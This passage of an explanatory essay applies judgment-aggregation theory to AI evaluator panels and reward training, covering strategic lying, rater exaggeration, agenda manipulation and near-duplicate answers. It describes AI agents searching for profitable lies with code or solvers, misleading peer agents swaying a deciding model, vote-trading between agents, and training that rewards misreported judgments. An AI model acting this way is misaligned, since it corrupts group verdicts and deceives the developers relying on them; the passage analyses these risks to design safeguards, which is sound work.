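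Checking a proposed lie is easy, since a computer can quickly work out the group's judgments with and without it and compare the distances. This places the problem in NP. To show that it is as hard as anything in NP, Endriss and colleagues translate another problem into it. In the *satisfiability problem*, one is given a logical formula φ with variables x₁ to xₘ and must decide whether any combination of true and false values makes φ true. Take any such formula and set up a panel of three. Its premises are x₁ to xₘ and two more propositions, y and z. Its conclusion is

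c = y or (φ and z)

and c appears on the agenda in m + 2 equivalent wordings.

| | Each of x₁ to xₘ | y | z | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | yes | no | no | no |
| Judge B | no | no | yes | depends on φ |
| Judge C | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Premise-based result | yes | no | no | no |

Judge C is the one who might report false judgments. If she is honest, the group disagrees with her about y and about all m + 2 wordings of c, so its distance from her judgments is m + 3. She cannot get y accepted, because A and B both reject it. But A and B disagree about z and about every x, so her vote decides those.

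1. If some combination of values makes φ true, C can report that combination and accept z. The group then accepts c in every wording. At worst it now disagrees with her about all the x's, y and z, a distance of m + 2, so the lie pays.
2. If no combination makes φ true, the group rejects c whatever C reports, since it rejects y. The distance stays at m + 3 or more, so no lie pays.

Judge C can therefore gain exactly when φ can be true. For example, if φ is "x₁ and not x₂", reporting honestly leaves C at a distance of 5. By rejecting x₂ and accepting z, C gets the group to accept c and cuts the distance to 3. A quick general method for finding useful lies would also quickly solve the satisfiability problem, which most computer scientists believe no method can do.

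De Haan (2016), in *Complexity Results for Manipulation, Bribery and Control of the Kemeny Procedure*, showed that lying successfully is even harder under the distance-based rule, which he calls the Kemeny procedure. Just checking whether a given lie works can require solving an NP-complete problem. An outsider who wants to bribe some of the evaluators faces the same level of difficulty.

These results give little protection in practice. They concern the worst case as agendas grow, and Endriss and colleagues and de Haan warn against reading too much into them. The original panel's agenda allows four consistent judgment sets, so an evaluator has only three lies to consider. With ten independent premises she has 1,023, and a computer can test each one almost instantly under the premise-based procedure. An AI agent that can write and run code could do this too, and could use standard satisfiability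 software for larger cases. Such software solves many large problems despite their worst-case difficulty. Keeping the other evaluators' votes secret makes the search harder, but it does not stop an outcome-oriented evaluator whose best strategy is to reject everything.

### Raters who exaggerate

Raters whose labels train a reward model can also gain by lying. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that raters label strategically once they understand how developers combine their labels, and that the Borda count implicit in reward training gives them an incentive to misreport.

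In the earlier example of 23 raters, answer C won with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Nine raters rank B first, C second and A third. If two of them falsely claim to prefer A to C, C drops to 23 points and A rises to 22, so B wins. Each rater compares three pairs, so two false labels out of 69 are enough to give B the highest reward.

This contest was close, and careless errors have less effect than targeted ones. Wu (2026) found in *Aligning to Illusions* that the reward signal halved only when between one sixth and one third of labels were corrupt. But the reward models' accuracy on pairs of answers hardly changed, so a developer who monitored only accuracy could miss the problem.

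#### A model of strategic feedback

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies what a developer can do about false reporting. In its model, each of k raters values answers by a weighted sum of known features and labels n comparisons. An honest rater's labels follow the Bradley–Terry model with her true weights, while a strategic rater labels as if she had different weights. The developer wants the policy with the highest average reward across raters. A training method is strategy-proof if no rater can expect to get a policy she values more by labeling with false weights.

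One of the paper's examples has two raters and two answers. Rater 1 values only usefulness and rater 2 values only caution. The numbers come from the paper, but these feature names are invented.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Caution | 0.5 | 0 |
| True average reward | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Average if rater 1 pretends to dislike caution | 0.25 | 0.375 |

A method that maximizes average reward chooses A when both raters label honestly. If rater 1 instead labels as if she disliked caution as much as she likes usefulness, the method chooses B. Her reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while rater 2's falls from 0.5 to zero. A similar lie also works when the method maximizes the reward of the worst-off rater.

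One rater can gain slightly by reporting false preferences while the group loses nearly all of its reward. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe a choice between two answers, the first of which everyone except one rater values highly. The second gives that rater a tiny benefit and the others nothing, but it also has a lot of some feature that nobody cares about, such as length. By pretending to care intensely about length, the rater gets the second answer chosen.

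#### The price of strategy-proofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any strategy-proof training method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average reward, where k is the number of participants. They prove this by treating training as an election.

1. Treat the raters as voters and the answers as candidates. Give each answer a feature of its own, so that raters can rank the answers in any order.
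2. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategy-proof method must then let one rater dictate, or else never choose from more than two answers.
3. Suppose one rater dictates. She values her favourite answer at 1 and her second choice at just under 1. All the others value her second choice at 1 and her favourite at almost nothing. The method picks her favourite, for a total reward of about 1, when her second choice would have given about k.
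4. If the method can choose from only two answers, everyone may value both at almost nothing.

The bound also applies to randomized methods. With nine raters, a strategy-proof method can lose eight ninths of the achievable reward, no matter how many labels each rater provides.

To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues add an assumption and settle for approximate strategy-proofness. Their algorithm, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps.

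1. Estimate each rater's weights from her own labels by maximum likelihood (the "MLE" of the name).
2. Around each estimate, mark out the range of weights that the labels leave plausible.
3. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights, and do this for every plausible combination.
4. Choose the policy whose reward is highest under the least favourable of these medians.

The median limits the effect of exaggeration. Suppose three raters give caution weights of −1, 0.5 and 2. Both the mean and the median are 0.5. If the third rater reports 200 instead of 2, the mean jumps to 66.5 but the median stays at 0.5.

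The added assumption is that a policy can raise or lower each feature without affecting the others. The best policy then depends only on whether each median weight is positive or negative. Kleine Buening and colleagues do not use the terms of judgment aggregation, but in those terms the raters are taking a majority vote on each feature, and the questions are not logically linked. Majority voting on such questions is consistent and strategy-proof. If making a policy more useful always makes it less cautious, the questions are linked again and the guarantee no longer applies.

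Even under the assumption, raters can gain a little, because estimation errors can make a weight near zero appear to have the wrong sign. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the two guarantees are

gain from lying ≤ κ · √(d/n)

loss of average reward ≤ √(d/k) + κ* · k · √(d/n)

where d is the number of features. The factors κ and κ* are smaller when the comparisons give better information about the possible policies and about the best policy, respectively. Four times as many comparisons per rater halve the possible gain from lying. But because of the factor k in the second guarantee, ten times as many raters must each label a hundred times as many comparisons to keep that term from growing.

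The term √(d/k) is the loss from using the median instead of the mean. Adding raters reduces this loss only if the median and mean converge, as they do when opinions are spread symmetrically. If 60 per cent of raters give caution a weight of −1 and 40 per cent give it a weight of 4, the mean is 1 but the median of a large group is −1. The algorithm would then make the model less cautious although more caution would raise the average reward, and recruiting more raters would not help. The median limits the effect of exaggeration partly by giving strong feelings no extra weight, even when they are sincere.

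#### Later proposals

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, ask which ways of combining weights are strategy-proof, setting aside how to estimate the weights. One is to take a separate vote on each choice between two answers that the model will face, which escapes the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem because each vote has only two options. Another is *random dictatorship*, which follows a randomly chosen person each time.

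Random dictatorship can lose an arbitrarily large share of the achievable welfare, for instance when nearly everyone slightly prefers an answer that severely harms a few people. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that the loss was limited in real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot replies, because such extreme conflicts did not arise.

They also show that ordinary pooled RLHF has the same average effect on people's welfare as answering each query by copying a random rater's label. If raters always choose the answer they prefer, nobody can gain by lying. But the Bradley–Terry model assumes that choices are partly random. A rater who would honestly pick an answer 70 per cent of the time can instead pick it every time, which pulls the model further towards her view.

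Developers could also weight raters so that truthful ones earn more influence or pay in the long run, as *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes. Manipulation is still possible when every rater is honest. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026) found in *Feedback Gerrymandering* that whoever assigns raters to items can steer the trained model.

### Pressure on a deciding agent

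Strategy-proofness concerns the judgments that participants finally submit. In groups of AI agents, a participant can also try to change what the others believe before they decide. Dietrich and List left strategic behavior during discussion to later research, and their theorem does not rule it out.

In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested a single agent that made the final decision after reading the opinions of five peers. The questions covered social bias, academic knowledge and the choice of software tools, and all had known answers. The researchers secretly told some peers to argue for a wrong answer.

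One or two misleading peers had little effect on the accuracy of most deciding agents, but accuracy fell sharply when three of the five peers were misleading. When all five were misleading, one model was right less than 10 per cent of the time. Accuracy fell further when the misleading peers were more capable or their arguments were longer. Appeals to credibility or logic could also sway the decision, depending on the task. Clear evidence in the question reduced the effect but did not remove it.

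The collapse at three is roughly what a plain majority vote among the peers would produce, so the deciding agent added little protection. An agent with no reason to suspect its peers should take five agreeing opinions seriously if they are independent. But in this test the peers all ran on the same model as the deciding agent, so even honest agreement among them would have been weaker evidence than it looked. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are well behind the current frontier, though Ko and colleagues found a similar weakness in a reasoning model.

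Agents that can talk to one another can also trade votes. Suppose three agents vote on whether to answer two unrelated requests. Agent 1 wants only the first answered, agent 2 wants only the second answered, and agent 3 wants neither answered. Honest voting rejects each request by two votes to one. If agents 1 and 2 agree to support both requests, both pass, and each of the two agents gains if it cares more about its own request than about the other's. Majority voting is strategy-proof here, but that means only that no agent can gain by lying alone. This limit matters when one developer or user controls several members of a panel.

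### Why honest motives cannot be assumed

Developers who try to make the premise-based procedure safe by building a panel of honest AI agents may fail because of how they reward the agents. If they reward agents according to the group's final verdict, an agent that misreports a premise loses no reward as long as the verdict scores well. Training could then produce outcome-oriented behaviour without any intention to deceive. This is an application of Dietrich and List's distinction to AI training, not an experimental result.

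Honest behaviour in tests isn't conclusive either. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (2026) presents a benchmark in which models vote in elections small enough for a program to check every possible ballot and determine whether lying would get a voter a better result. It distinguishes a model's honesty from its ability to reason about the voting rule, because a model that votes sincerely may have failed to notice that a lie would help it. A more capable successor with the same motives might notice.

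An agent's apparent motives can also shift with the wording of its task. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models a choice between individual and group interests, worded in two logically equivalent ways. The second option was chosen in 4.3 per cent of responses to one wording and 68.8 per cent of responses to the other. The experiment did not test honesty, but its results make it risky to infer an agent's motives from a single version of a task. Wu found that 15 AI judges almost always gave in to explicit social pressure, so an agent that forms honest judgments may not report them.

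Developers could try to make agents reason-oriented by rewarding each one only for its own judgments on the premises. This can work for factual premises with known answers, such as whether a document contains a claim. A premise such as "the user has a legitimate need" may have no known answer to score against. If developers reward agreement with the other judges instead, an agent that expects to be in the minority has a new reason to misreport, because it scores better by reporting the view it expects the majority to hold than by reporting its own.

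## How much can the person who sets the questions decide the answer?

A panel of honest evaluators can still be manipulated. The *agenda setter*, who chooses which propositions they judge and in what order, can sometimes reverse the verdict without changing anyone's mind.

### One disagreement, three results

Dietrich (2006) imagines a cabinet split into three equal camps. The ministers disagree about whether the government can afford a budget deficit (a), whether spending on education should rise (b), and whether b holds if a does (a → b).

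| Proposition | Camp 1 | Camp 2 | Camp 3 | Result of a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | accepts | accepts | rejects | accepted |
| a → b | accepts | rejects | accepts | accepted |
| b | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejected |

This example follows the same pattern as List's government example, except that the cabinet may vote on only some of the propositions. If the agenda contains a and b, majorities accept a and reject b, so spending stays where it is. If it contains a and a → b, majorities accept both, so b follows and education spending rises. If it contains all three, the majority judgments are inconsistent. A minister who wants more money for education can therefore get it by replacing b with a → b on the agenda.

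Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, describes a central bank chair who reverses the board's conclusion by changing the questions. He knows that most board members don't expect inflation, so he drops that question. He asks instead whether the economy will grow and whether growth implies inflation. A different majority accepts each proposition, and together the two propositions imply inflation.

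This substitution can fail, because if the ministers had rejected a and accepted a → b, nothing would have followed about b. A more careful minister would put a and "a if and only if b" on the agenda. Camps 1 and 3 accept the second proposition, since camp 3 rejects both a and b. The majority judgments again imply b, but now any complete and consistent pair of answers would imply either b or not b.

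The *scope* of an agenda contains every proposition that any complete and consistent set of answers to it settles. *General agenda manipulation* can change the agenda in any way. *Logical agenda manipulation* keeps the scope the same and only rewords the problem, as the careful minister does.

An agenda setter can also change the three evaluators' decision. When they vote on need (p) and little harm (q), both pass and the assistant answers. If the agenda setter replaces q with "p if and only if q", only evaluator 1 accepts the new premise, because the other two each accept one of p and q and reject the other. The panel then accepts p and rejects "p if and only if q", so it must conclude that q is false, and the assistant refuses. In each pair, the premises are logically independent and together settle r, so the premise-based procedure works equally well with either pair.

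### The price of protection

Dietrich's 2006 article matches each kind of manipulation with a form of independence that prevents it. Each form requires the group to decide certain propositions using only the individual judgments on those propositions.

| Propositions the group must decide this way | What the agenda setter can no longer do |
|---|---|
| Those on the agenda (independence) | Reverse a judgment by adding or removing other propositions |
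| Complete descriptions of the case, such as "p and not q" (independence on states of the world) | Reverse a judgment by logical manipulation |
| Everything in the scope (strong independence) | Reverse a judgment by any change of agenda |

These guarantees assume that people's own judgments don't depend on the agenda, that the group's judgments are consistent and complete, and that the group decides a given proposition by the same method on every agenda. The last guarantee also needs a monotonicity condition. Majority voting satisfies the first form of independence, but this did not help the cabinet because the minister removed b itself.

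The stronger forms of independence are almost impossible to satisfy. Dietrich proves that a rule with universal domain, collective rationality and independence on states of the world must be either a dictatorship or a constant rule, which returns the same judgment set whatever people think. The same is true if strong independence replaces independence on states of the world. The theorem covers every agenda that contains at least two propositions without a trivial relation between them, such as equivalence. It therefore applies even to two unconnected questions, on which majority voting never produces a contradiction.

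In the proof, independence on states of the world means that whether the group adopts a judgment set depends only on who holds exactly that set. Two propositions that are not trivially related allow at least three judgment sets. Dietrich shows that the group must adopt any set that everyone holds, unless the rule gives the same result whatever people judge.

1. Let everyone hold A, so that the group adopts A.
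2. Switch people from A to B one at a time. Whenever the group still adopts A after a switch, move that person on to C. The same people hold A as before this second move, so the group keeps A.
3. For some person, i, the switch to B must change the result. Otherwise everyone would end up holding C while the group adopted A.
4. That switch affects only who holds A and who holds B. Since the group drops A, it must adopt B, although only i holds it.
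5. The others can now change to any judgment sets they like. If they avoid B, its supporters stay the same, and if they join B, the extra support cannot hurt it. So the group adopts B whenever i holds it.
6. The same argument gives every judgment set a dictator. They must all be the same person, because two dictators could hold different sets.

Dietrich later considered a weaker protection, which covers only judgments on propositions that appear on both agendas and any judgment that everyone shares, whether stated or implied. On nearly every agenda with three or more questions, dictatorships are still the only rules that provide this protection and also adopt any judgment set that everyone holds.

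The exception is an agenda whose propositions form a scale, such as "the harm is at most slight", "at most moderate" and "at most severe". Majority voting then returns the judgments of the evaluator in the middle. But the agenda setter can still reverse a judgment that the group's votes only imply, by putting it to a vote. Suppose three evaluators rate the harm as slight, moderate and severe. Majorities reject "at most slight" and accept "at most moderate", which implies that the harm is moderate. But two of the three say no if the agenda setter asks directly whether it is moderate.

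These theorems show that an agenda setter can manipulate the outcome for some profiles, but not that she always can. Dietrich also notes that an agenda setter's choice of agendas is usually limited; a bank's chair, for example, cannot remove every financial question from the board's meeting.

### The order of the questions

A *sequential priority rule* decides propositions one at a time in a given order. If the group's earlier judgments settle the next proposition, the rule accepts what they imply. Otherwise it follows the majority. The premise-based procedure is a special case in which the premises come first. For the three evaluators, the six possible orders of the propositions give three different results.

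| Order | Judgments the group takes from majorities | Judgment that follows | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| p, q, r or q, p, r | legitimate need, little harm | should answer | answer |
| p, r, q or r, p, q | legitimate need, should not answer | more than little harm | refuse |
| q, r, p or r, q, p | little harm, should not answer | no legitimate need | refuse |

The group's result goes against the majority on whichever proposition comes last. The three results are the judgment sets of evaluators 1, 2 and 3, so whoever sets the order chooses which evaluator the group agrees with.

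List (2002), in *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions*, proves that asking the questions in different orders can lead to contradictory judgments only when the initial majority judgments are inconsistent. This is true of six of the 64 possible combinations of the evaluators' judgments. But he also proves that no vote-counting method that treats all evaluators equally can always give complete judgments that don't depend on the order.

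The order of votes can even override a unanimous view. In List's example, three members of a government are deciding whether to increase the budgets for education, health and defence. Each wants to increase a different two. Nobody wants to raise taxes, but all agree that increasing all three budgets would require it. If they vote on taxes first, they reject the rise, accept more for education and health, and must then refuse more for defence. If they vote on the budgets first, all three increases pass and the government must raise taxes against everyone's wishes.

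An agenda setter may get her way even when participants see what she is doing. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022) models a legislature where one person proposes a series of policies, choosing each proposal after seeing the result of the previous vote. Under a condition that holds in many rich policy settings, she gets her favourite policy in every equilibrium, even though the voters anticipate how their votes will affect later proposals. The voters choose among policies, so the result does not transfer directly to linked judgments.

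#### Reasons for choosing an order

It is sometimes reasonable for the order of decisions to affect the outcome. List accepts giving earlier decisions priority when a court has to follow precedent, when a government might lose credibility by breaking a commitment, or when a decision would cost too much to reverse. Pettit and the legal theorist Bruce Chapman also point out that propositions can differ in status, as constitutional principles and ordinary laws do.

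Dietrich argues that full protection would be undesirable even if it were possible, because strong independence would stop a group from deriving r from p and q. He therefore requires independence only for premises.

This reply works well for the three evaluators. Need and harm are their reasons for or against answering, so both should come before r, and the order of p and q then makes no difference. The reply also excludes "p if and only if q" as a premise, because nobody thinks that a match between need and harm is a reason to answer. The reply is weaker when several sets of premises are reasonable. For example, one developer might ask about harm as a whole while another asks separately how likely and how severe it would be, and the structure of the reasons does not determine which developer is right.

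### Who writes the criteria for AI?

In AI development, whoever writes a rubric or constitution acts as an agenda setter. This is an application of the theory, but it fits Bachmann and colleagues' description of current practice, in which a few people usually make the important design choices.

Whoever writes a rubric also decides how finely to divide each concern, and the effect of dividing it depends on how the developer combines the judgments. Suppose an answer needs an average of 6 to pass, and it scores 9 for accuracy and 4 for safety. It passes with 6.5. If safety is then split into separate criteria for the user, other people and the public, and the answer scores 4 on each, its average falls to 5.25 and it fails, because safety now makes up three quarters of the average instead of half.

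Under majority voting on premises, the same division can make safety count for less. Suppose each of three evaluators sees a serious danger to a different one of these groups, so all three reject the claim that the answer is safe. If they vote on the three kinds of safety separately, each kind still passes by two votes to one. The three employees who judged the safety device disagreed in this way.

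The agenda setter can also influence the result by merging several issues into one, which *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) calls a "bundling attack". If the three evaluators vote only on the combined statement "the need is legitimate and the harm is little", a majority rejects it, even though a majority accepts each half.

One possible correction is to give overlapping criteria less weight. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) develops such a method for sets of benchmarks that partly measure the same thing. It places the benchmarks in a space and splits one vote from each nearby point equally among the benchmarks within a fixed distance of that point. If the rubric used this method, three safety criteria at the same point would share the weight of one, and the answer would pass again. But somebody must first decide whether the criteria express one concern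 or three.

### Near-duplicate answers

When developers train a reward model on comparisons, the answers they show raters are part of the agenda. Because Bradley–Terry rewards follow the Borda count, adding near-copies of one answer can change which answer gets the highest reward. This can happen with the 23 raters whose majorities formed a cycle if the developer adds copies of answer B and raters split evenly between any two copies.

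| Copies of B added | A's points | Points for each version of B | C's points | Highest reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 24 | 25 | C |
| 1 | 32 | 35.5 | 35 | B |
| 9 | 128 | 127.5 | 115 | A |

Each copy of B adds 12 points to A, 11.5 to B and 10 to C, because A does best against B. The developer can make any of the three answers win by choosing the number of copies, with no change in the raters' opinions. Copies can also change the winner by accident, since language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer.

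Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, call a training method *robust to approximate clones* if adding an answer sufficiently close to an existing one changes the rewards by as little as one likes. The two similar answers must also receive similar rewards. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the standard Bradley–Terry method, with a penalty on large rewards, is not robust. They propose minimizing a weighted loss instead:

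L(r) = − Σ w(y) · w(z) · P(y ≻ z) · log σ(r(y) − r(z)) + (λ/2) Σ w(y) · r(y)²

The last term is the penalty, and λ sets its strength. The weight w(y) is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to y than to any other answer in the data. An answer with many near-copies shares its region with them, so each has little weight. If A, B and C start with equal weights and the copies of B divide B's share, C keeps the highest reward however many copies the developer adds.

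In one example, the possible answers fill a square with sides of length 1, and the data contains answers at three corners. The answer at (1, 1) has a weight of 37.5 per cent. Adding a near-copy at (0.9, 1) cuts the original's weight to 2.5 per cent and gives the copy 39.5 per cent. Their combined weight rises only to 42 per cent, so the other two answers lose little. The uneven split between the original and the copy matters less than it seems because they receive similar rewards.

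Procaccia and colleagues proved that the weighted method is robust if raters value similar answers similarly. They also tested it on descriptions of Paris. GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and simulated three kinds of raters, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Under the standard method, adding near-copies changed the topic with the highest average reward from romance to art. Under the weighted method, the rewards stayed roughly the same. The test shows that the problem can arise with realistic text, but it doesn't measure how often the problem arises with human raters and ordinary data.

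The correction depends on how the developer measures similarity, so whoever chooses the measure takes over some of the agenda setter's power. Halpern and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only relative to a chosen way of representing answers, a distance between them and a space of possible answers. A measure based on wording could treat two medical answers that differ only in the word "not" as near-copies. Raters would value those answers very differently, so the proof's assumption would fail.

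Replacing rewards with maximal lotteries does not remove the problem. Halpern and colleagues note that adding an exact copy of an option does not affect these lotteries, but adding a near-copy can, however similar it is to the original.

#### Limiting a flood of copies

Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*, study similar weights for social media, where an attacker can post thousands of versions of one message. If a feed gives every post an equal chance of appearing, an attacker who adds m messages to s existing posts gets a share of

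m / (s + m)

With ten existing posts and 90 new messages, the attacker gets 90 per cent.

One method links all posts within a certain distance of each other and groups posts that have exactly the same links. It gives each group an equal share and divides that share among the group's members. It repeats this for a range of distances and averages the results. If there are ten unrelated posts and 90 exact copies of one of them, that post and its copies together get only 10 per cent of the total.

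For inexact copies, Berriaud and colleagues prove a limit on the attacker's share that depends on how different the messages are, not on how many there are, so the attacker can gain more only by producing dissimilar messages. The method works with any measure of distance, but the researchers say people should agree on the measure openly, since it decides what counts as a copy.

### Copies of a model on a panel

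An agenda setter who also chooses the judges can duplicate judges instead. Suppose the developer adds two copies of evaluator 1 to the original panel, and the copies always vote as it does. Evaluator 1 and its copies then hold three of the five votes, so the panel accepts p, q and r and the assistant answers. If the developer adds two copies of evaluator 2 instead, the assistant refuses because of the harm. The rule still satisfies anonymity because it treats every seat equally, but the copied model is a dictator because its votes always decide the outcome.

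Social choice theorists call a rule *false-name-proof* if nobody can gain by taking part under several identities. The simplest protection for an AI panel is to give each model one vote, however many copies of it are running. This does not help when different models make the same mistakes, as Kohli's nine judges often did even when they came from different developers.

Applying the similarity weights to judges as well as answers would be risky. A near-copy of an answer adds little information about what raters want, but a second judge who agrees with the first may have reached the same view independently. Discounting judges for agreeing would weaken real majorities and give human raters less influence for holding a common opinion. Developers therefore have better reason to discount judges for sharing an origin, such as the same underlying model, than for giving similar verdicts. This is an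 inference from the theory, and Kohli's results suggest that a shared origin can be hard to identify.

### Safeguards

The central bank's chair could choose his questions well because he already knew how the board would vote. A developer can make this harder by publishing the criteria, their order, the answers for comparison and the similarity measure before collecting any judgments. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that a deliberative council with expert advisers could settle questions about how the process should work. There is little direct evidence on how well these proposals would prevent manipulation of AI panels.

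List shows that even when the order is fixed in advance, participants may have a reason to report false judgments if another order would have changed the result. Drawing the order at random would take the choice away from the agenda setter, but the three evaluators' assistant would then answer with probability one third and refuse with probability two thirds.

Developers can also test whether the verdict depends on the agenda. If each judge gives a complete and consistent set of judgments, those judgments determine the judge's position on everything in the agenda's scope, so the developer can calculate what the panel would have decided under other orders or equivalent sets of premises without asking further questions. If the verdict changes, the developer should examine it more closely, or at least give an explicit reason for preferring one agenda.

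This calculation does not cover cases where the judges answer differently when the questions change. Gold and List (2004), in *Framing as Path Dependence*, trace such framing effects to the order in which a single agent considers a target proposition and several background propositions. In an example from List's earlier paper, a man is inclined to accept that young people should be free to plan their own lives, and that this would make compulsory national service unjustifiable. He is also inclined to accept that national service reduces crime, and that this would justify it. He rejects national service if he considers freedom first and accepts it if he considers crime first.

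There is evidence that AI judges' verdicts depend on how the questions are posed. In Rao and Callison-Burch's study, switching between judging criteria together and separately changed more of the models' verdicts than repeating the same request did. In the experiment with 82 models, a logically equivalent rewording greatly changed which option the models chose. Dietrich's guarantees assume that individual judgments do not shift like this. A developer therefore needs to test alternative wordings on the judges too, and to repeat each wording several times to distinguish the agenda's effect from random variation.
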